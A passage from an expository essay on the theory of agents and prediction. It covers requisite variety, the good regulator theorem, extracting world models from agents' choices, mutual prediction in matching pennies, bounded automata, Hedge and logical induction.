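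Randomising helps more than the theorem suggests. A predictor that tosses a fair coin gets half the bits right on average, whatever the sequence, while a deterministic one gets every bit wrong when the sequence is built from the opposite of its predictions. Legg notes that randomising doesn't remove the basic problem, because a program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and always output the bit the predictor is less likely to choose, which limits its success rate to about half. Even so, some randomising predictors have regret guarantees that hold for arbitrary sequences.

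The theorem measures the complexity of a predictor's program before it receives any data. The program that looks for repeating blocks may be only a few hundred bits long, but once it has stored the million tosses, the program and its data together have a complexity of about a million bits. A simple agent can therefore become complex by learning, so comparing its original program with its environment may be misleading.

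Data don't help with the opposite sequence, though. Anyone with the predictor's program can regenerate the first *t* bits of that sequence from *t* alone. After *t* rounds, the program and its data together are therefore only about log₂ t bits more complex than the program at the start. Legg says that to predict the hardest sequences, a predictor needs special information that it can't learn just by observing them. The theorem gives a minimum for what must be built into a predictor, which may eventually contain far more.

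### Enough responses

A controller may not need to predict if it can see a disturbance and respond in time. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, compared the number of disturbances with the number of available responses in his law of requisite variety. Suppose the weather cools a room by between zero and three degrees, and a heater can either stay off or add one degree. The heater can fully offset one degree of cooling, but not two or three.

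| Cooling by the weather | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0 | +1 |
| 1 degree | −1 | 0 |
| 2 degrees | −2 | −1 |
| 3 degrees | −3 | −2 |

The four results in each column are all different, so with a given heater setting, each result can come from only one kind of weather. With two settings, it can come from at most two. The four kinds of weather must therefore lead to at least two different results, however cleverly someone controls the heater. Turning it on when the weather takes away one or three degrees achieves this minimum, with results of 0 and −2. In general, if no column repeats a result,

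number of results ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

A heater that could also add two or three degrees would be able to keep the temperature constant.

The law requires a controller to have enough responses, but the controller can still be simple. The rule "add as many degrees as the weather takes away" is equally short whether the heater has four settings or four million. The law also counts only disturbances that lead to different results. In a perfectly insulated room, the weather would make no difference, so the controller would need only one response.

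### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) makes the much stronger claim that a regulator must be isomorphic to what it regulates, or have the same structure, to be "maximally both successful and simple".

What they prove is more modest. They measure success by the entropy of the results, which is low when the same few results keep occurring:

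H = −Σ p·log₂ p, summed over all results, where *p* is the probability of each.

If the four kinds of weather are equally likely, the best heater strategy produces 0 and −2 half the time each, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the controller instead tosses a coin to choose its response whenever the weather takes away one degree, the results 0, −1 and −2 have probabilities of 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2, and the entropy rises to 1.41 bits. Randomising between responses is never best by this measure if they lead to different results, and is an unnecessary complication if they lead to the same one. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to a given state of the system in the same way.

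Conant and Ashby call a regulator a model of a system if its responses are a function of the system's states. By this definition, a heater that is always off counts as a model of the weather outside a perfectly insulated room. Their measure of success, low entropy in the outcomes, is also odd, because a room that is always three degrees too cold has an entropy of zero and so counts as perfectly regulated.

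John Wentworth writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the title and summary of the original good regulator paper may be the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. The forum post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* concludes that the main theorem is correct but trivial.

Wentworth also gives a condition under which a regulator must build a model. The regulator must compress its observations of the system into a small memory before it finds out which of many tasks it has to perform. For example, someone watches 100 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and writes a short note. A colleague who has only the note is later offered a ticket that pays out if the next toss is heads, at a price nobody knew in advance. To decide well at every price, the colleague needs the number of heads but not their order. There are 101 possible numbers, so the note needs only 7 bits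 instead of the 100 needed to record every toss. The shortest adequate note is a model of the coin's bias that leaves out everything else about the tosses.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the slogan but change what it means to have a model. A thermostat illustrates their idea. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 21 degrees, turns it on at 19, and otherwise leaves it as it is. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heater on, the temperature stays between 19 and 21 degrees. The only combinations that can occur are "on" with 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" with 20 or 21.

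An observer can read these combinations as beliefs. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 19 or 20, and when it is off, 20 or 21. After each measurement, the thermostat's new state matches what someone with those beliefs could conclude. Virgo and colleagues prove that, in deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, an agent can keep itself and its environment within a desired set of states if and only if an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that the goal is met.

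These models may be trivial. The theorem attributes beliefs even to a doorstop, because it holds a door open, but those beliefs never change. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues explicitly reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must begin by making a model. Their theorem sets no minimum for the agent's complexity. A thermostat with two states can regulate a house with millions of states, provided that the rest of the house doesn't change how the temperature responds to the heater.

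### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

A thermostat has only one goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their argument challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations because the world is its own best model.

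The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent changes such as a door jamming for good. A goal is a series of subgoals, such as "eventually reach state 7, then go directly to state 3", or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest series. Given the same goal and history, the agent's policy always returns the same action.

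The main assumption is that for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem shows that the policy alone is enough to estimate every such P with an error of at most

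√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 201, the error is at most 0.053. Reducing this bound to a tenth takes about a hundred times the depth. For P = 0.01, with the same δ and *n*, the bound is about 0.0105, which is as large as the probability itself, so an agent of this kind may know nothing about rare events.

The proof estimates a probability from a choice the agent makes. Suppose pulling a lever opens a box with probability 0.3. The agent's goal is either to press a red button and then pull the lever ten times with at most *k* successes, or to press a blue button and then pull it ten times with more than *k*. It can't influence the lever, so its best choice is the button for the more likely result. The probability of at most two successes is 0.38, so for *k* = 2 the agent presses blue. The probability of at most three is 0.65, so for *k* = 3 it presses red.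 The switch at three out of ten suggests a probability of about 0.3. Only the first action matters, so the lever doesn't have to be pulled. An agent with δ = 0.5 might switch at two or four instead, but goals with more pulls give a more accurate estimate.

The result requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next state, its policy may reveal nothing about the probabilities. For example, if all actions had the same effects, every policy would be optimal for such goals, whatever those effects were.

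They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Increasing the goal depth from 10 to 600 reduced the mean error of the extracted probabilities from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000. Much of the remaining error probably comes from the agents rather than the extraction, since 500 steps allow only about five tries for each of the 100 combinations of state and action. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the extraction still worked.

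However, these agents were built to estimate the transition probabilities from experience and plan with them, so they already used a model. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model from choices alone. It doesn't test whether an agent designed without a model ends up with one, so that claim depends on the proof.

### From 20 states to a world that contains the agent

The extraction procedure is a fixed, short program, so a policy can't have a much shorter description than the model it yields. In this respect the theorem resembles Legg's. An agent that is general enough must be roughly as complex as an approximate description of its environment. But that description can be short even when the environment is huge, as it is for the counter with 2^1000 states.

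The theorem implies much less about memory. Its agent sees the complete state of the environment in every round, so it doesn't have to store it, whereas an embedded agent sees only a small part of the world. The environment also doesn't include the agent itself. It could include another agent that learns, but only if the first agent sees the other's memory as part of the state. Otherwise, the same action in the same visible state could have different effects as the other agent learned.

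The theorem implies that an agent without room for an accurate model of its environment must do badly at some goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks only if it can feasibly learn how its environment works.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and don't see the full state. For agents that randomise, δ must be below one half, because an agent that always chooses between the red and blue buttons by coin toss can do at least half as well as the best one, yet its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. With 100 pulls of the lever, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.053 to 0.079.

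The extension to hidden states holds even if all states look the same to the agent. In that case, the agent can choose a button and then act at random until it has pulled the lever often enough. It needs to know the probability only to choose the button. This strategy is optimal only because the goals have no deadline, and in a world with 2^1000 states it could take longer than the age of the universe. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might be false if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

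The goals in this version still refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that an optimal agent need not know the underlying world if its goals refer only to observations, but leaves open which parts of that world it would have to know. The case of observation-only goals is closer to that of an embedded agent, whose goals usually involve a few features of the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly treats a model as a representation of only the properties that matter for its purpose.

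## What happens when the environment contains another agent of equal power?

Two agents that share a world can't both have more memory than their environments. Each is part of the other's environment, so each would need more memory than the other, which is impossible. The same goes for computing speed. A theory that works only for an agent larger than its environment can therefore apply to at most one agent in any world.

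MIRI adds that the realizability assumption can contradict itself when there are several agents, because an agent's beliefs determine its actions, and those actions are part of what the others are trying to predict. For an agent alone, the assumption may be false but is usually at least consistent.

### Two predictors and two coins

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin at the same moment. The matcher wins one coin from the other player if both coins show the same side, and the mismatcher wins one if they differ. This is the two-door game with a rival instead of a machine. One player hides the coin and the other looks for it.

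Suppose both players in matching pennies are deterministic and choose the best action given their predictions of each other. One player loses each round. If the loser had predicted correctly, they would have shown the other side of the coin and won, so their prediction must have been wrong. The players therefore can't both predict correctly in any round, however much computing power they have.

The sequence whose every term is the opposite of a predictor's guess leads to a similar contradiction, but someone has to construct that sequence on purpose. Here the contradiction arises even though both players are only trying to win, not to refute predictions.

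If the players try to predict each other by running each other's programs, neither finishes, because the matcher simulates the mismatcher, who is simulating the matcher, and so on.

Mutual prediction causes no contradiction when the players' interests agree. If both win whenever the coins match, each can predict that the other will show heads, show heads too, and be right. The contradiction in matching pennies comes from combining accurate prediction with opposed interests.

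### Tossing the coin instead

Randomising removes the contradiction. Let *q* be the probability that the mismatcher shows heads. The matcher's expected winnings are then

heads: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1
tails: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q.

If the mismatcher shows heads with probability *q* = 0.6, the matcher earns an average of 0.2 coins per round by showing heads and loses 0.2 by showing tails, so the matcher should always show heads. A mismatcher who foresees this should never show heads, which contradicts *q* = 0.6. Every other value except 1/2 also leads to a contradiction. At 1/2, the matcher's two options are equally good. Similarly, the mismatcher's options are equally good only if the matcher shows heads half the time.

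When both agents toss fair coins, each knows the other's policy exactly. Neither can tell which side will come up next, but a correct prediction now only has to give the right probabilities. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy, which makes the pair of policies a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to choose each move with probability one third.

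A weakness of the solution is that a player facing a fair coin wins nothing on average whatever it does, so it has no reason to toss a fair coin itself. A matcher that always shows heads does equally well until the mismatcher notices and starts showing tails.

Another of MIRI's reservations is that agents in an equilibrium are given knowledge of their world. Agents that have to learn this need priors with a grain of truth about each other's policies, and constructing reasonable priors of this kind is called the grain of truth problem.

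### What a grain of truth guarantees

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with a prior over the other players' policies, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It chooses a policy that maximises its expected payoff, with later rounds counting for less. If the priors are compatible with the policies the players actually use, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. For the priors to be compatible, it is enough that each contains a grain of truth, meaning that it assigns positive probability to the other players' actual policies.

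The claim about prediction is close to the bound on a Bayesian's log-loss. If the matcher's prior contains a grain of truth, however small, its total excess loss is finite, so its predictions must become almost as good as those of someone who knew the mismatcher's policy from the start.

Players who predict each other correctly and respond as well as possible almost satisfy the definition of a Nash equilibrium. They may still be wrong about how others would react to actions that nobody takes, but Kalai and Lehrer show that some Nash equilibrium leads to approximately the same play.

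So almost everything depends on the priors. For a single agent, we could try to guarantee a grain of truth by making the hypothesis class large enough, but with several agents, enlarging the class also changes what they do.

### The best response falls outside the class

The economist John Nachbar illustrates the difficulty with a small example in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996). Each player of matching pennies believes that the other either always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin. Suppose that each possibility has a prior weight of 1/3, and that in the first round the matcher shows heads and the mismatcher shows tails.

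The matcher now considers "always tails" twice as likely as a fair coin, so it switches to tails. The mismatcher, having seen heads, expects more heads and stays with tails. Both show tails in the second round, and the matcher wins. The mismatcher has now seen one head and one tail, which rules out both constant policies and leaves only the fair coin. Every action is equally good against a fair coin, so the mismatcher has no reason to stop showing tails, and it can lose every later round while remaining certain that its opponent is tossing a fair coin.

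The best response to these priors is to wait for the opponent's first move and then stick to the appropriate side. This policy isn't one of the three that the players consider possible. We could add it to the class, but then the best response would also become more complicated, because it would have to distinguish more cases.

Nachbar's theorem shows that this happens quite generally. It assumes that each player has a set of "conventional" policies, and that these sets are neutral between the players and between their actions. The sets can't depend on the payoffs, and having more actions can't make a set smaller. A set that contains a policy must also contain trivial variants of it, such as one that shows heads wherever the original shows tails. A set that contains a randomising policy must also contain a deterministic version of it. The policies that remember only the last ten rounds form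 a neutral set, and so do all the policies that a computer program can carry out.

Nachbar then asks for two things:

1. Whatever conventional policies the players use, each learns to predict the course of play.
2. Each player has a conventional policy that is a best response to its prior.

If neither player has a weakly dominant policy (one that is never worse than any alternative) and the players are impatient enough, no priors can meet both requirements for both players. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, this is true however patient the players are.

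The proof for matching pennies starts by supposing that a deterministic conventional policy is a best response to the matcher's prior. The mismatcher then has a policy that always shows the opposite side and so wins every round. This policy is a trivial variant of the matcher's, so neutrality makes it conventional too, and the matcher must be able to learn to predict it. But a matcher who could predict the next loss would change its action, so the original policy wasn't a best response. Randomising doesn't help, because if randomising between several policies is a best response, each of them is a best response by itself.

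If an agent's prior over possible opponents includes all programs, no program can be a best response to that prior, much as AIXI isn't computable. The complexity comes from not knowing which opponent the agent faces, since a program can respond perfectly well to many individual opponents when it knows in advance which one it will face.

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the theorem. For a large class of repeated games, no beliefs meet all three conditions of being learnable, consistent with the players' own best responses, and sufficiently diverse.

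The theorem allows priors that are designed to fit each other. Two players who are certain from the start that the other tosses a fair coin have more than a grain of truth, and tossing a fair coin is a best response. But they begin in equilibrium, so learning doesn't explain how they got there. Nachbar also claims only that cautious priors alone can't rule out a failure to learn, not that learning will usually fail.

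Players can also do reasonably well without accurately predicting each other. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent's next move will follow the frequencies of its past moves, and chooses the best reply. In matching pennies, each player shows heads about half the time in the long run, as in equilibrium, although neither chooses at random. In some games with more actions, however, fictitious play falls into cycles that the players never notice, even though any observer would.

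### Rational players who never learn to predict

All this might be due to Bayesian priors, so Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, put no restrictions on how the players learn. In their example, friends play matching pennies for an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides come up. Each knows how much they like every prize but not how much the other does.

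Suppose the matcher values a win with heads at 1.03 and a win with tails at 0.98. Losing costs it 1.00 when it shows heads and 0.99 when it shows tails. Its two options are equally good when

1.03q − 1.00(1 − q) = −0.99q + 0.98(1 − q),

which gives *q* = 0.495. The matcher is willing to toss a coin only if it believes that the probability of heads is exactly 0.495. At 0.496 it strictly prefers heads, and at 0.494 it strictly prefers tails.

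The players will almost certainly never make a prediction that leaves them exactly indifferent. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so a player can have arrived at only finitely many predictions. Its tastes were drawn from a continuous range before the game, so the probability that one of those predictions makes it exactly indifferent is zero. Both players therefore choose a definite side in every round. But two deterministic players of matching pennies can't both predict correctly, so at least one of them is badly wrong in every round.

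This argument covers players who care only about the current round, and J. S. Jordan had used it earlier to show that such players can't learn to play a mixed equilibrium. Foster and Young extend the result to players of any degree of patience, under these conditions:

- The underlying game has two players with exactly opposed payoffs, and in all its equilibria both players use every action with positive probability.
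- Before the first round, independent random draws from a small continuous range shift each payoff slightly. Players know the distribution of these shifts but see only their own payoffs.
- The players maximise their expected payoffs exactly, and learn only from each other's actions.

If the range is small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict. That means the average squared error of its predicted probabilities doesn't go to zero. Play also doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium.

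The result depends heavily on exact maximisation. If the matcher in the example faces a fair coin, showing heads earns it 0.015 on average and showing tails loses it 0.005. Tossing a fair coin of its own earns it 0.005, only 0.01 less per round than always showing heads. If both players accept such losses, they can toss fair coins forever and predict each other's probabilities perfectly. The result may well not apply to real agents, which never optimise exactly.

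Nachbar's obstacle is harder to avoid this way. He shows that the conflict persists for impatient players whose policies are programs with access to coin tosses, even if those policies only have to be nearly optimal after every history, provided the allowed shortfall is small enough.

### How much is extra memory worth?

If equals can't outpredict each other, one player must be larger to gain an advantage. We can measure how much larger using finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and a table gives the next state for every action the opponent might take. An automaton with 1,024 states has ten bits of memory.

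In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991), each player chooses an automaton of limited size, possibly at random, and the two automata play forever. Each player's score is their long-run average payoff per round.

A player that knows which automaton it faces needs no more states than its opponent, because a machine with *n* states can follow an *n*-state opponent from state to state and always give the best reply. If the player doesn't know which automaton it faces, it must first identify the opponent from the opponent's moves. Ben-Porath shows that a large enough automaton can do this against every *n*-state opponent, using at most *n* states for each possible opponent.

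In matching pennies, an automaton with *n* states has two possible actions in each state and *n* possible next states for each of the opponent's two moves, so there are at most 2^n · n^(2n) different automata. For *n* = 2 there are 64, so 128 states are enough to beat them all. For *n* = 10, the same method needs about 10^24 states.

A moderate advantage in size, by contrast, makes almost no difference. Let the larger automaton have *m* states. Ben-Porath's main theorem is that if (ln *m*)/*n* goes to zero as *n* grows, the larger player's advantage disappears, and the average payoff approaches the value of a single round in which both players may randomise. In matching pennies this value is zero. The condition holds if *m* is any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

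The smaller player defends itself by tossing a coin *n* times before the game and then repeating the resulting list forever. The larger machine starts each pass through the list in one of its *m* states. From any given state, its number of correct guesses during one pass has the same distribution as the number of heads in *n* fair tosses, so the probability that it guesses more than 60% correctly is at most e^(−n/50).

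For *n* = 1,000, this is about two in a billion. If the larger machine has a million states, the probability that any of them leads to more than 60% correct guesses is therefore at most about 0.2%. If the smaller machine has 10,000 states and the larger has a hundred million, the same calculation puts the probability that any state leads to more than 55% correct guesses below one in ten trillion.

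Neyman and Spencer (2008) found how large *m* must be for reliable prediction in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*. If each player has two actions, the threshold is about 2^n. In matching pennies, a machine with 2.001^n states wins almost every round in the limit, and one with 1.999^n states falls only slightly short. They left open how much a machine of intermediate size, such as 1.5^n, can gain.

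An automaton with *n* states must return to an earlier state within *n* + 1 rounds. If the larger player guesses every move in between correctly, it can repeat the same moves and win forever. A random list of *n* guesses has a probability of about 2^−n of being entirely right, so the larger player needs enough memory to try about 2^n lists.

The smaller player needs log₂ *n* bits of memory, and the larger one needs about *n*. To predict a 30-bit opponent reliably, a player may need a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes. For a 100-bit opponent, it would need about 10^30 bits.

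The smaller player is simple only in memory, though, because its program has to contain the whole list of tosses. The larger player needs so much memory because it has to learn that list by observation.

These results concern averages over an endless game and don't account for how long the prediction takes to work. Trying 2^100 lists, at a hundred rounds each, would take longer than any real game lasts. More memory can shorten the search. Neyman and Spencer mention that in a game of limited length, a player with unlimited memory can predict an automaton of *n* states if the game lasts much longer than *n* · ln *n* rounds. For *n* = 1,000, *n* · ln *n* is about 7,000.

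The list of tosses is strong evidence against the claim that a general agent must model environments as complex as itself. A player with almost no memory can break even against one with far more, without representing its opponent at all. But random play can only break even. Even against a mismatcher that always shows heads, a matcher with a random list wins only half the rounds on average, and it would have to learn something about its opponent to do better.

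### Cooperation between players that can't count

Limited memory can even help when the players' interests are only partly opposed. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 points and the other gets none.

In a single round, defecting is always better. If the players know they will play exactly 100 rounds, defecting is also better in the last one, since nobody can retaliate. So both expect defection in round 100, which removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round. Perfectly rational players therefore get 100 points each, although they could have got 300 each by always cooperating.

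Now suppose both players must use automata with at most 99 states. Each chooses a two-state machine that cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Against this machine, an opponent that defects only in the last round gets 301 points, one more than by cooperating throughout. But it needs 100 states to count the rounds. Defecting for the first time in round 99 earns 299 points, and starting earlier earns less. Neither player can gain by switching to another allowed machine, so cooperating for all 100 rounds is an equilibrium.

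According to Ben-Porath, Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation is possible in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma even if the bounds on the players' complexity are very large. Two agents that can model the whole game might therefore do worse against each other than two agents that can't.

### Does predicting an agent mean running it?

Kosoy has argued that it is almost a tautology that nobody can accurately predict an agent without running it, because any algorithm that predicts the agent accurately can be considered an instance of that agent. If this is right, an agent that predicts several others of its own size has to do all of their thinking as well as its own.

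The argument works if "accurately" means in every possible situation. A program that gives the agent's action after every history has the same policy as the agent, so it is the same agent if agents are defined only by their policies.

Two programs with the same policy can take very different amounts of time to run. Suppose an agent calculates a million digits of pi before each round and then opens the left door regardless of the result. A predictor that always answers "left door" is correct after every history and needs almost no computation. It doesn't repeat the agent's calculations, though whether it counts as an instance of the agent depends on how we define one.

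Such shortcuts don't always exist, as Lloyd's contrary decider shows. Kosoy's remark is therefore plausible for the hardest cases, including opponents that use all their computing power to avoid prediction, but it goes too far as a claim about every agent.

A predictor also rarely needs the other agent's whole policy, because it doesn't need to know what that agent would do after histories that never occur. In the endless game against the list of random tosses, it needs only the next toss, which it can look up once it has stored the list.

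An agent may fail to respond optimally to an equally powerful agent even when it can read the other's program. Nachbar discusses a version of game theory, which he traces to the economist Ken Binmore, in which each player receives a full description of the other's decision procedure before acting. No procedure for matching pennies is a best response to every possible opponent, because some opponents use the description to work out the procedure's choice and do the opposite. When the players' interests agree, a player can sometimes read the other's program without having to run it, as when the program is just the instruction "show heads".

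Kosoy concludes from her remark that a theory of intelligence should describe the general properties of agents instead of predicting their individual actions.

### Foreseeing a win without foreseeing the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes a related argument that an agent cannot always predict exactly what a smarter agent will do. If a weak chess player could always predict a world champion's exact move, the weak player could make the same moves and play as well as the champion. A weaker player must therefore be unsure about some of the champion's moves. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had written about the difficulty of portraying characters more intelligent than their author.

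Yet the weak player can be almost certain that the champion will win. Chess ratings make such predictions using a single number for each player. In the usual formula, a player rated *d* points higher has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

The weak player's log-loss can be much higher for predicting the champion's moves than for predicting the result. Suppose the champion wins in 40 moves, and at each move the weak player considers three moves equally likely, one of which is the move the champion plays. The total log-loss for predicting the moves is then 40 · ln 3, or about 44. If we ignore draws, the log-loss for predicting the win with a probability of 0.99 is about 0.01.

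Yudkowsky's point is compatible with Kosoy's remark if "predicting an agent" means predicting its actions. But his point makes the remark a much weaker argument about coping with other agents, because an agent usually needs to know how things will turn out for it. For example, someone who hires a better chess player to play for them doesn't need to predict the player's moves.

To make this kind of prediction, the weak player has to know what the champion is trying to achieve and that the champion is better at it. Ratings estimate relative skill from past results, so they are less reliable for an opponent nobody has played before or a game with new rules. They are also little help in predicting a contest between equals, since the formula gives each player an expected score of one half.

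In matching pennies, a forecast of defeat can be useful because a player can make it without predicting individual moves. A matcher that expects to be outguessed can choose by tossing a fair coin, without working out how its opponent would outguess it. The opponent can then do no better than chance, so the forecast no longer holds.

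## Can an agent do well with a model of only part of its environment?

If every hypothesis has to describe everything an agent observes, a small agent in a large world has only false hypotheses. One response is to look for guarantees that hold even though the agent will never have a complete and true hypothesis.

### Two wrong hypotheses about a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a Bayesian agent considers only two hypotheses: that the coin is fair, and that it lands heads 80% of the time. The fair hypothesis has a log-loss of 0.693 on every toss. The other has an average log-loss of

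−0.6 · ln 0.8 − 0.4 · ln 0.2 = 0.778.

The odds therefore drift towards the fair hypothesis. After 1,000 tosses, they usually favour it by more than a billion billion to one. The agent has become certain of a false hypothesis because the only alternative it considers is worse.

If the coin landed heads 66.1% of the time, both hypotheses would have the same average log-loss. The odds would then wander back and forth forever, as they do for an agent that sees a fair coin and considers only probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 for heads.

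The hypothesis that predicts better can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose again that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and that before each toss the agent can pay 0.55 coins for a ticket that pays one coin on heads. The ticket is worth 0.6 coins, but the agent is sure it is worth 0.5, so it never buys one and misses out on about 500 coins over 10,000 tosses. It would have bought every ticket if it had believed the hypothesis with the higher log-loss.

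We could let the agent consider every possible bias of the coin, which would solve the problem with the tickets. But the tosses might not be independent. Suppose they come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. An agent that starts with all biases equally likely predicts heads with a probability close to the share of heads so far. At the end of each run, about two thirds of all tosses have shown the side that has just come up, so the agent gives that side a probability of about 2/3 on the next toss, which shows the other side. It continues to expect the wrong side for about the first third of the new run. Over 20 runs, or about a million tosses, it expects the wrong side about 350,000 times, while an agent that always predicts the same side as last time is wrong about 20 times.

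### Following the best of several experts

In prediction with expert advice, the learner doesn't need any hypothesis to be true. An expert is any rule that recommends an action, such as "buy the ticket". The learner tracks how much it would have lost by following each expert, and tries to do nearly as well as the best one.

One algorithm for this is Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in the 1990s. With *N* experts, it works as follows:

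1. Give each expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and do what it recommends.
3. Observe every expert's loss ℓ for the round, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiply its weight by e^(−ηℓ).

The number η sets how quickly the weights of bad experts shrink. If we replaced ℓ with log-loss and set η to 1, each weight would be multiplied by the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome, which is Bayes' rule. Hedge can use any bounded loss, including coins lost on tickets.

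The bound on its regret comes from tracking the total weight *W*, which starts at *N*. Let *m* be the learner's expected loss in a round, which is the average of the experts' losses, weighted by the probability of picking each. The round multiplies *W* by the corresponding average of e^(−ηℓ). By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, this average is at most e^(−ηm + η²/8). If *L* is the learner's total expected loss after *T* rounds, then

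W ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

*W* is also at least as large as the weight of any one expert. An expert with a total loss of Lᵢ has a weight of e^(−ηLᵢ), so

e^(−ηLᵢ) ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

L − Lᵢ ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 · ln N / T), and then

L − Lᵢ ≤ √(T · ln N / 2).

This derivation doesn't depend on where the losses come from. The bound holds even if the program that generates them is far larger than the learner, or if no program could generate them. The environment can even use the learner's probabilities to set the losses, as long as the random pick isn't revealed to it until the losses are set.

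For the tickets, we can use two experts, "buy" and "don't buy". Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is 59 coins. Buying every ticket earns about 500 coins, so Hedge earns at least about 441 on average, while the Bayesian earns nothing. For the runs of doubling length, we can use three experts, "heads", "tails" and "the same side as last time". Hedge makes at most about 780 mistakes on average in a million tosses.

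The bound on regret grows only slowly as experts are added. Over 10,000 rounds, it is 186 coins with 1,000 experts and 263 with a million. Extra experts do take more memory, since each needs its own weight.

Like the Bayesian bound on log-loss, this guarantee is of little use if all the experts are bad. Hedge also requires knowing what each expert would have lost. The agent at the two doors can work this out because it always sees where the coin was, but a doctor sees only the effects of the treatment the patient received. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that with this poorer feedback, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. For N = 1,000 policies and T = 10,000 rounds, √(NT) is about 3,200. For a million policies it is 100,000, which is more than the learner could lose in that many rounds.

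The comparison also treats the environment's past behaviour as fixed, but an opponent that reacts to the learner's choices might have behaved differently if the learner had followed another expert.

### Betting on unfinished calculations

In the game where the digits of pi decide where the coin is, an agent with only a second to think should presumably assign a probability of about 1/2 to the coin being on the left in round one quadrillion. But a standard Bayesian knows all the consequences of its hypotheses, so its probability has to be 0 or 1.

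MIRI explains why we can't simply give the agent a prior over mathematical statements and let it update on each new proof. No computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so a computable prior contains no correct hypothesis. As proofs come in, the agent's beliefs swing wildly instead of approaching reasonable estimates. One of the usual arguments for Bayesian beliefs is that nobody can make a Dutch book, a series of bets that is sure to lose, against a Bayesian. That argument also fails here, because someone who has worked out more consequences of the same axioms can make one against an agent that has worked out fewer.

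*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, weakens this requirement so that a computable reasoner can meet it. The paper treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for a share in each of many mathematical statements. A share pays one coin if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven statements.

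A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell. Its running time on day *n* must be at most polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ steps. The amounts it trades must vary continuously with the prices, so it can't suddenly switch from buying to selling when a price passes 0.5.

We can calculate a trader's worth under every assignment of true or false to statements that is consistent with the proofs so far. The trader exploits the market if, across all days and all such assignments, its worth never falls below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. For example, it might risk at most ten coins for an unlimited gain. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind exploits its prices.

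For example, suppose the statement for day *n* is "digit number 2^n of pi is a 7". By day 100, nobody could compute the digit in time. If only a tenth of these digits are sevens but the reasoner always sets the price at 0.3, a trader could sell one share, wait for the theorem prover to settle the statement, and then sell another. The trader would gain an average of 0.2 coins per share forever, so the prices would violate the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the digits show no pattern that such traders could use, the price must approach 0.1.

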